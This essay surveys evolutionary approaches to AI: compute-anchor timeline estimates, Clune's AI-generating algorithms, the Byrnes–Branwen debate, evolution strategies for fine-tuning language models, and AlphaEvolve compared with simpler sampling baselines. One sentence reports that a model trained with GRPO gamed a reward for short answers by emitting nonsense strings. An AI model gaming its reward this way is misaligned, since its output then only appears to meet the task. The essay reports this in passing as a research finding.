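The largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. The evolution anchor is 2×10^14 times larger. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the time needed to close the gap is:

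ln(2×10^14) / ln(5) ≈ 32.9 / 1.61 ≈ 20 years

At fourfold or sixfold growth, the ends of Epoch AI's range, the answer would be about 24 or 18 years. The same calculation works for the other anchors. The lifetime and genome medians in the table come from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. The lifetime anchor is based on the computation one human brain does while a person grows up, and the genome anchor is based on a model with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes.

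| Anchor | Operations | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^27 | 2 | under 1 |
| Neural networks | 10^31 to 10^38 | 2×10^4 to 2×10^11 | 6 to 16 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2×10^6 | 9 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2×10^14 | 20 |

Cotra put the most weight on the neural network estimates, which assume that developers scale up networks of the kind they already train. On her estimates, repeating evolution takes more computation than any other route, and methods that need less would probably succeed years earlier. This counts against the claim that evolving AI is the most likely route, even though people often cite the evolution anchor as grounds for optimism about AI in general.

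The estimate of twenty years also depends on fivefold annual growth, which may not last. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that this source could run out around 2027. Without it, growth would be about threefold a year and closing the gap would take some 31 years, unless developers compensated by using more chips. Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012 that ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, faster hardware alone would take 96 years to close the gap.

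Growth in the largest known training run may already have stalled. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) named Grok 4 as the largest model and gave the same estimate of its training compute that Epoch AI still gave ten months later. Fivefold growth a year would have raised the record to almost 2×10^27 FLOP in that time. Developers often keep these figures secret, so a larger run may well exist. But they also have reasons to use their computing power in other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have used a lot of it on experiments to find better training methods, and that testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

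The 10^41 figure may be too low, because it covers brains but not the world they lived in. Sempere objects that this world already existed for evolution, whereas a programmer would have to simulate it. One reader replied, under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, that the other anchors also leave out the environment, and that it isn't obvious why simulating it should take a larger share of the computation for evolution than for them. The amount of computation depends on how detailed the world has to be. A perfect copy of physics would require an infeasible amount, but a world of puzzles designed to reward reasoning might require little.

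### How much direction could save

Premise 4, that people can direct the search better than nature did, reduces the estimate of how much computation the search needs. Natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence, and it often worked against larger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of evolution was unrelated to intelligence, such as the continual adaptation of immune systems and parasites to each other, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. A programmer could select for intelligence directly, set tests that become gradually harder, and avoid changes that are known to fail.

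Nobody knows how much this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If the saving applies to Cotra's figure, 5 orders would cut the requirement to 10^36 operations and the wait to about 13 years, and 10 orders would cut the wait to 6 years. A saving of 25 orders would leave 10^16 operations, which the fastest supercomputer of 2012 could do in one second. Evolutionary searches have used vastly more computation than that without producing anything close to a human mind, so a saving of 25 orders is hard to believe. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

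Even developers with enough computation for an evolutionary search would have to consider other uses for it. According to *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the best known use of a fixed amount of computation is to train one big model, rather than divide it among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. Developers can still use small models to tune the training process before the large run.

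### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, wanted to keep what made evolution succeed without using as much computation. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) contrasts this approach with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence separately and someone later combines them. He lists dozens of candidate blocks, such as memory, planning and curiosity, and expects combining them to be extremely difficult, because a block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. He writes that the project might need a team on the scale of the Apollo programme.

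An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would learn as much of this as possible by itself. Clune's proposal has three pillars:

1. The algorithm searches for the architecture, meaning how a network's parts connect. By 2019 such searches had already beaten human designs on standard image tests.
2. It also learns how to learn. An outer training process adjusts a network so that it picks up new tasks more quickly. One method from Clune's group learned to resist catastrophic forgetting over 600 tasks in a row.
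3. It generates the environments in which the networks learn, in a useful order, as a school moves from counting to algebra.

Clune considers the third pillar the hardest, and his reasons also show the limits of directing evolution. A program that plays Go against itself can improve for a very long time, but it will never learn to drive, because nothing in its world involves driving. Scoring intelligence directly doesn't work either. In an example Clune borrows from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone tries to evolve intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests. All the bacteria fail, so the experimenter can't use the scores to choose which ones to keep. Scores can also mislead. Someone who wanted a microwave oven and rewarded engineers for heating food slightly faster each year would have missed radar, the technology that led to the microwave. People who know what result they want therefore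 have less control over a search than premise 4 suggests.

Clune thinks either path could produce general AI first. He considers the AI-GA path more likely to do so, with high uncertainty, because learned systems have repeatedly replaced handmade ones and because a search can easily use more computing power as it becomes available. He also calls it the only approach "that we are certain can work", because it has already worked on Earth. But he notes that evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, and leaves open how researchers could get a similar result with the computation available in the coming years.

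Clune says that methods other than evolution, including gradient-based ones, can run the outer process of an AI-GA, so his argument supports automation more than evolution. Language models, the systems that advanced most after 2019, don't fit neatly into either of his paths. People designed their architecture and training procedure, as on the manual path, but didn't assemble hundreds of separate parts. Training on text supplied many of the abilities that Clune expected researchers to invent one by one.

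### Byrnes, Branwen and who writes the learning algorithm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects people to go on designing the learning algorithm. Many people who worry about AI compare training to evolution and the trained model to a brain. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, prefers a different comparison:

| Humans | Machines |
|---|---|
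| The genome | The code that people write to train and run a model |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

The table has no row for evolution because engineers now do what evolution did. The human genome is under a gigabyte, too small to hold most of what an adult knows, so Byrnes thinks it mainly encodes a way of learning, which programmers can also write.

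Byrnes argues against a forecast with three parts. First, an automated outer process finds an inner algorithm. Second, the outer process does most of the design, so people can't tell how the inner algorithm learns. Third, the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself and can keep building up knowledge after the outer process has stopped. Byrnes accepts that AGI may involve any two of these, but he doubts that it will involve all three. The outer process can be gradient descent, so his argument covers more than evolutionary search.

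One of his reasons is that automated search works best for programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second, and nobody could write out every way a truck might look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer.

Slow training runs limit how much information a search can gain. Suppose each candidate needs a month of training before anyone can score it, and a company tests a thousand at once. Picking the best of a thousand supplies about 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. After ten years the search would have gained about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, which is roughly two lines of text. Byrnes argues that this is enough to tune the settings of an algorithm that people designed, but not to design a new one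 from scratch. The calculation is less discouraging if the variants are not random, as in AlphaEvolve, where a language model generates them using knowledge from its training.

Byrnes also expects an evolved learner to run slowly. A search limited to neural network operations may build a clumsy imitation of memory or sorting, even though the chip has fast circuits for both. He thinks this could slow the program down by orders of magnitude. A commenter disagreed and expected a well-chosen architecture to run almost any useful algorithm with far less than a tenfold slowdown, but neither of them had measurements.

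Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied in the comments that Byrnes had ignored both Sutton's bitter lesson and the research on automating the design of learning algorithms, including Clune's. He gave three main examples. AutoML-Zero evolves machine-learning programs from basic mathematical operations. Population-based training evolved groups of agents for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. A search by Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021) arrived at temporal-difference learning, a well-known method in which a program corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final result.

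Byrnes responded mainly to Co-Reyes. He pointed out that the search supplied only a short formula for the error that training should reduce, and that he would have to write thousands of lines of ordinary code before he could use it. The researchers had also made sure that their search could express existing methods, so he wasn't surprised that it found one. This is a good response to Co-Reyes, but AutoML-Zero is a harder case for him because people supply much less of the design.

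On the bitter lesson, Byrnes replied that every success in Sutton's essay used a learning algorithm that a person had written. He reads Sutton as warning against hand-coding facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess. Clune and Branwen extend the warning to hand-coding the learning algorithm. Sutton's examples don't show who is right, because they include no case in which researchers tackled the same problem with both a hand-written learning algorithm and one found by search.

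Other commenters raised GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do a new task after reading a few examples, although nobody had programmed that ability and its weights didn't change. Byrnes replied that it couldn't keep learning this way indefinitely, but he had already called this the weakest part of his case. It has become weaker since, because agents can now work through unfamiliar problems by reading the results of their own attempts. However, this supports the comparison with evolution more than it supports evolutionary search, since GPT-3 got its ability from gradient descent.

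## Evolutionary search and gradient descent compared

Developers trained GPT-3 by gradient descent mainly because it cost less than evolutionary search would have. Whitelam and colleagues proved that a simple evolutionary scheme is equivalent to gradient descent, but only when averaged over many runs. Developers have to pay for each run, and in a large network a single evolutionary step can go in an almost random direction.

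### How each method changes the weights

Gradient descent uses backpropagation to find how each weight affects the network's error. The training program runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that skipping the backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation. One gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the network, however many weights it has.

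A genetic algorithm uses only scores. One generation might go as follows:

1. The program tests 100 networks that have the same wiring but different weights.
2. It keeps the 20 with the highest scores and deletes the others.
3. It makes 80 new networks. For each one it picks two survivors as parents and copies some weights from one parent and the rest from the other. This is crossover.
4. It adds small random numbers to some of the new weights. This is mutation.
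5. The 20 survivors and their 80 offspring form the next generation.

Crossover can damage a neural network, because the weights within each parent are tuned to work together and may not work when mixed with the other parent's. Some researchers therefore use mutation alone.

An evolution strategy, in its modern form, has one parent and keeps none of the offspring. The program makes many copies of the parent, adds random noise to the weights of each, scores them all, and averages the noise weighted by score. Salimans and colleagues write the result as:

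g = (1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σε_i) ε_i

Here θ is the list of the parent's weights and *n* is the number of copies. For copy *i*, the program draws ε_i, a list with one random number per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number σ sets the size of the noise, so copy *i* has the weights θ + σε_i. *F* is the score and Σ sums the terms for all the copies. The result, *g*, estimates the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The program moves the parent to θ + α*g*, where α is the step size, and starts again.

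Suppose a network has only two weights and a score of 10. Raising the first weight by 1 would add 5 points and raising the second by 1 would add 2, so the true gradient is (5, 2). The program sets σ to 0.1 and draws the noise (1.2, −0.4) for one copy and its mirror image, (−1.2, 0.4), for another. The copies score 10.52 and 9.48, and the formula gives *g* = (6.24, −2.08). Following this estimate would correctly raise the first weight but wrongly lower the second. The error arises because each copy gets a single score for both changes combined, and in the first copy the gain from raising the first weight outweighed the loss from lowering the second.

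### The cost of a good direction

Such mistakes average out as the number of copies grows, but a network with more weights produces more of them. The size of the problem is easy to calculate if the score is linear, meaning that each weight has a constant effect, as in the example, and if the program subtracts the parent's score, F(θ), from each copy's score. Subtracting the parent's score doesn't change the average estimate, because the noise averages zero, but it makes individual estimates vary less.

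The average of *g* is then the true gradient. However, its expected squared length is 1 + (d+1)/n times that of the true gradient, where *d* is the number of weights, and all of the excess is random error. A cosine measures how well two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. Here it is roughly:

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d+1)/n)

With a million weights and a thousand copies, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is 1/√1001, or about 0.03, so the estimate is about 88 degrees off. Raising the cosine to 0.7 would take about a million copies. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient for the same data using the compute of three runs.

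### Where selection has the advantage

Backpropagation requires a score that changes smoothly with the model's weights, and many useful scores don't. If a model writes a program that either passes a test or fails it, a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the result the same, so the gradient is zero. An evolution strategy averages the score over many copies of the model with random changes to their weights, and this average does change smoothly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to reward a model according to how its answer to a question relates to its separate account of what it knows. Standard gradient methods have trouble with a reward that depends on two outputs.

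Reinforcement learning can also use pass-or-fail scores, but it has to determine which actions, such as words or moves in a game, contributed to the result. If a game gives only one result at the end, the randomness in a simple reinforcement-learning estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of moves. An evolution strategy adds its noise once, to the weights, so the randomness in its estimate doesn't grow with the length of the game in the same way. Salimans and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks if actions have only short-lived effects, because reinforcement learning can then ignore distant rewards.

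Evolutionary search can also change things that have no gradient, such as the number of neurons in a network, the connections between them, or weights that must be whole numbers. It needs very little communication between computers. If every machine starts with the same random seeds, each can reconstruct the others' noise and only has to send its score, whereas a full gradient for a model with 7 billion weights would take 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. On one simulated walking task, Salimans and colleagues cut the training time from 11 hours on 18 processor cores to 10 minutes on 1,440.

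A deceptive objective is a score that rises as the search gets further from a solution. For example, a robot might have to leave a maze whose exit is just behind a wall. If the score is closeness to the exit, the search will favour robots that drive into the wall over robots that start on the long way round. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search ignores the exit and rewards robots for ending up where earlier robots haven't been. In their maze experiments, it found the way out much more reliably than a search that rewarded closeness. They argue that ambitious goals are generally deceptive, because the steps towards them rarely resemble the goal. Radar technology, for example, led to the microwave oven.

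The argument for rewarding novelty is a good one against using naive scores, but it supports evolution less than it seems to. Someone still has to decide which differences count as novel, and outside a small maze, a system can keep finding new behaviors that are useless. Reinforcement learning can also reward novelty, and evolution with an ordinary score gets stuck as other methods do. The evolution strategy that Salimans and colleagues tested scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most early actions earn nothing, so it had no differences between its copies' scores to learn from.

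### From small networks to billions of weights

Researchers have evolved neural networks for decades, a practice called neuroevolution. Some systems evolve only the weights. Others, such as Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's NEAT (2002), start with very small networks and add neurons and connections by mutation.

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived interest in evolution strategies in 2017. Their method beat A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and did worse on the other 28. It used about the same computation as A3C but roughly three times as many frames of play. It needed up to eight times as much practice as a strong gradient-based method on the harder simulated-robot tasks, though less on some easy ones.

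These networks were small. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier searches of this kind, including genetic algorithms that used only mutation, had reached a few million weights at most. The cosine formula made the method look hopeless for a model with billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues still tried it on seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per generation.

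They fine-tuned the models, which means they trained finished models further to improve them at one task. In this task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can use 100, 50, 6 and 3 to make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The main comparison was with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and gradient descent makes the better-than-average answers more likely. With the same number of evaluations, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average and GRPO by 21.

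Qiu and colleagues also rewarded one model for short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes earned the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. The model didn't do this in their tests when trained with the evolution strategy, even without the penalty.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, went in the other direction and used enormous populations. Memory was the obstacle, because noise for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes almost 17 million random numbers per copy. Their method, EGGROLL, draws two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplies them together to fill the matrix. A graphics processor can then run many copies at once, using the shared weights plus a correction for each copy that takes little compute. This made training about a hundred times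 faster at large population sizes. Each copy's noise is limited to a very restricted set of patterns, but averaging many copies removes the restriction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that for a matrix of this width, generating noise this way adds only 0.098% to the randomness of the estimate, under a simplified model of the score.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights, raising its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. They couldn't compare it with GRPO, which needed too much memory at that size. On smaller models, with the same hardware and time, EGGROLL did better than GRPO on Countdown. But they used RWKV, a type of model that leaves more memory free for extra copies. On Qwen, a more conventional model, the two methods did about equally well.

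### Replications

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison at Berkeley with the code from *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They tested two models on four tasks, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the methods as within three or four points of each other, which is true of most of the results, but on Countdown with a Llama model the gap was 22 points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found a small advantage for the evolution strategy on all four of their tasks when it ran for 300 generations. All four groups used Countdown:

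| Study | Model | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7 1.5B | 35% | 23% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |

The first four rows show where the two groups' results differ. On the Llama model, both groups got nearly the same accuracy from the evolution strategy, but Abdi and colleagues got much higher accuracy from GRPO. On the Qwen model, Abdi and colleagues got better results from both methods, and the difference was much larger for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues did search for good GRPO settings for each model, but most of the large advantage they reported for the evolution strategy still seems to come from weak GRPO results.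 The two methods probably perform similarly on tasks like this one.

Despite these results, evolution strategies often need a lot of processor time, as *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. Anyone without many machines to run copies in parallel therefore has to wait a long time.

Abdi and colleagues' main criticism was that the evolution strategy made models forget. They trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, object that this result came from one model, one training task and one test, and that the model may have overfitted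 because there was so little training data.

Hoy and colleagues ran a broader experiment, training a model on four tasks in a row and testing its general knowledge after each one. Its score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, the model gained 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and lost 1.3 under GRPO. The evolution strategy therefore seems to cause some loss of knowledge, but "catastrophic" is too strong a word for it.

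### Why thirty copies can be enough

For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the cosine formula gives about 0.00007. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result expressed as a ratio, with the model moving about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. The estimate is therefore very poor, but the formula does not measure whether the irrelevant movement does any harm.

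In their analysis, the expected progress in the useful direction doesn't depend on the number of copies. Extra copies only shrink the random movement, and so reduce a penalty of:

α² tr(Q) / 2N

*N* is the number of copies, which the earlier formula called *n*. *Q* describes how sharply the score bends downwards as the weights move in each direction, and tr(Q) adds this up over all directions. If most directions are flat, tr(Q) is small and a modest *N* makes the penalty negligible, so adding more copies barely increases the gain per step. When Dailey and colleagues measured this on Sudoku puzzles with a 7-billion-weight model, the gain levelled off at about 30 copies.

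Independent evidence suggests that most directions are flat for fine-tuning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that developers can fine-tune a language model about as well by adjusting a few settings, each of which changes many weights at once, as by adjusting every weight separately. Salimans and colleagues had already given a simple example of how this can happen, in which giving a model every input twice doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. A pretrained model may have a lot of this redundancy.

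A population of 30 may not be the minimum either. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved several models with a population of 2. They attribute earlier failures largely to how researchers designed and rescaled the scores.

Flat directions also explain why the weights move so far. Movement that nothing opposes becomes a random walk, and Hoy and colleagues derive its expected length after *T* generations as α√(dT/N). Their model had about 4 billion weights, and they used 30 copies and a step size of 0.00075. After 100 generations the formula gives:

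0.00075 × √(4×10^9 × 100 / 30) ≈ 87

They measured 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO, so almost all of the change that the evolution strategy made was drift. Drift that is harmless for Countdown may still harm general knowledge. That would explain the forgetting, and also why, in their experiments, stopping after 100 generations protected earlier skills much better than running for 300.

Dailey and colleagues also found that the parent kept improving even though, for much of a training run, all 30 copies scored worse than it did. Similarly, someone near the top of a ridge who can only test spots ten metres away might find that all of them are lower. If the spots to the east are less low than those to the west, a small step east is still a good idea. Moving the parent a short way towards only the best copy also worked, but not as well as using the weighted average.

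Evolution strategies are an odd kind of evolution, because no member of the population survives and none needs to be better than its parent. In Dailey and colleagues' analysis, the useful part of each step is the part that follows the gradient, so the method works as a very noisy form of gradient estimation. They nevertheless call the mechanism a new paradigm, different from gradient descent.

Something closer to ordinary selection may also work near a well-trained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add random noise to a large model many times, keep the variants that do best at a task and combine their answers by vote. They report results competitive with GRPO and evolution strategies, and conclude that large models are surrounded by task specialists. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this conclusion on school mathematics problems, using 300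 variants of each of 18 models. It kept the best 20 variants and tried them on new problems. The search found real specialists in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the chosen variants still beat the original model on the new problems.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then got equal or better ones on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights. They added random biases to the model's output scores, selected the best versions and combined their answers by vote. Variety and voting may therefore explain much of what Gan and Isola saw. This doesn't undermine the evolution strategies, which improve a single model without voting.

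### Pretraining

Every large model in the comparisons with GRPO had been pretrained by gradient descent before an evolution strategy fine-tuned it. No published result appears to show a competitive language model pretrained from scratch with an evolution strategy.

Sarkar and colleagues used evolutionary search to train a tiny six-layer network with whole-number weights to predict the next character of a text. Its error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a six-layer Transformer (the usual design for language models) trained by backpropagation. But evolution took a population of 1,048,576 and about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and a population of 2 did much worse. Both methods used the same amount of text per step, so the result suggests that a developer with little data and a lot of spare computation could gain from evolution. However, both networks were far too small to be useful.

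*EA4LLM* (2025) reports that an evolution strategy with a population of 30 steadily reduced the error of models with up to 32 billion weights, and needed less than a quarter of the usual memory for the larger ones. The falling error shows that training makes progress, but not that it could produce a model as good as one trained by backpropagation. Researchers are still working on the problem, as in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026), so this could change.

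Pretraining is probably harder than fine-tuning for evolution strategies. In pretraining, a passage of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 predictions, and backpropagation uses the error on each one to adjust every weight. An evolution strategy adds those errors into one score for each copy of the model and loses the information in the individual errors. In fine-tuning on Countdown, an answer of 1,000 tokens is marked only right or wrong, so GRPO also has just one number to use. Evolution strategies compete best where gradient methods also have little information. Gan and Isola report that helpful variants are extremely rare around small models and become common only around large, well-pretrained ones, which also suggests that pretraining is harder.

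## Evolutionary search guided by language models

Evolution strategies change a model's weights, but evolutionary search can also change a program's source code. AlphaEvolve is the best-known system that uses a language model to write the program variants.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, tried their system on many mathematical problems. One is to place 26 circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the radii add up to as much as possible. A run goes roughly as follows:

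1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program might put 25 circles of radius 0.1 in five rows of five and squeeze the last one into a gap between four others, for a total of about 2.541.
2. The evaluator runs the program, checks that every circle is inside the square and that no two overlap, and adds up the radii.
3. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its score in an archive.
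4. It picks some programs from the archive and puts their code into a prompt, along with the person's instructions.
5. A Gemini model replies with edits. It might replace the fixed rows with a routine that keeps adjusting the centres and radii until no circle can grow.
6. The evaluator scores the edited program. If the program is valid and ranks high enough, it joins the archive, and the loop returns to step 4.

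According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve keeps the programs in its archive varied with techniques such as islands and MAP-Elites. Islands are separate populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best one in each cell. A short program that scores 2.60 can therefore survive alongside a long one that scores 2.62, and may be easier to improve.

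The search changes a program rather than the list of circles itself. That program can run its own search, such as trying thousands of arrangements and returning the best one, so a single good edit can greatly improve the result.

### Results in mathematics and at Google

AlphaEvolve's best packing has a total of 2.63586. According to Wikipedia, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on 75% of about 50 open problems and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal balls that all touch a central ball in 11 dimensions.

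Its most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Strassen's method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49. The saving compounds for large matrices, because a program can split a matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, split each block the same way, and save one multiplication in 49 at every level. With ten levels, the new method needs (48/49)^10, or about 81%, as many multiplications as Strassen's.

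In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They noted that a good formulation of the problem, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could determine whether AlphaEvolve improved a result or got stuck.

Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own computers. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiler-generated code among its uses. The scheduling program recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle, for example when a machine runs out of memory but still has free processors. A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google had deployed algorithms from the system across critical parts of its infrastructure.

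One of these improvements sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that drives AlphaEvolve, without changing how the models learn. It made a matrix multiplication routine used in training 23% faster, which Google said cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the computation used for training grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a one-off saving of 1% equals about two days of growth.

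### Tests against simpler search

These results don't show that evolution was necessary, because a strong language model might write equally good programs if researchers asked it many times and kept the best answer. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is closed-source, so they compared ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, with two simpler methods.

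In independent sampling, the model gets the same prompt every time, and a script keeps the best result. In conditioned sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, receives a random selection of those that ran successfully, and writes another batch. This repeats for a few rounds. Neither method favours high-scoring programs until the end. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and $20 per problem, enough for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve.

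Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Some of the results were:

| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
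| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Balls touching in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Conditioned sampling still lets the model learn from earlier attempts, so the comparison mainly tests selection, the preference for better candidates during the search. Selection seems to have added little on these problems, but the evidence is limited because Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

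The bottom row of the table also shows the limits of a $20 budget. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and people gave it more knowledge of the problems. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proving open theorems and found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

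The prompt and problem statement that people wrote before the search began made a larger difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known total and suggests where to put the large circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one with a minimal prompt. On the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the old bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and stopped there. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

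Sampling also did well in other areas. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten competitions. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimization problems.

Some evidence supports the other side. FormalEvolve is a system that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *FormalEvolve* (2026) compares the system with a matched control at 100 model calls per problem. The system's translations led to complete proofs for 13 of 100 problems in one collection, against 9 for the control, and for 45 of 186 in another, against 40. The gains are small, and a method that only repaired faulty translations led to 46 complete proofs in the second collection.

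A single coding agent is another alternative to evolutionary search, because it can already write a program, test it and try again. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex and two evolutionary systems the task of making a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible, all with GPT-5.4. Codex's best program took 1,667 cycles, far fewer than the 2,464 of OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve. But Codex found that program in the fourth round and made no further progress. AEvo, which puts a coding agent inside an evolutionary loop, reached 1,138 cycles after 99 rounds. Coding agents often stop once improvements become difficult, even if their instructions encourage a long search, so an outer loop may help partly by making them continue.

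### "Evolution or Illusion?"

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers compare these systems. Most papers report one seed (a run from a fresh start), or at most three, for a fixed number of iterations. Oved and colleagues at IBM ran three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, with 40 seeds of 200 iterations for each, using the same small OpenAI model throughout.

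From these records they calculated the best score that a researcher could expect from any smaller number of seeds and iterations. The winner often depended on the budget. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply to many places, the expected scores after 200 iterations were (in thousandths):

| Strategy | One seed | Best of 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
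| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX moves from last place to first. Its results probably vary more from run to run, which hurts someone who runs it once but helps someone who can run it 40 times and keep the best result.

The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a budget of about 800 candidates on PRISM, a scheduling task, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. On another scheduling task, AdaEvolve stopped improving after about 40 iterations, so a researcher who ran it for 200 would waste most of the money.

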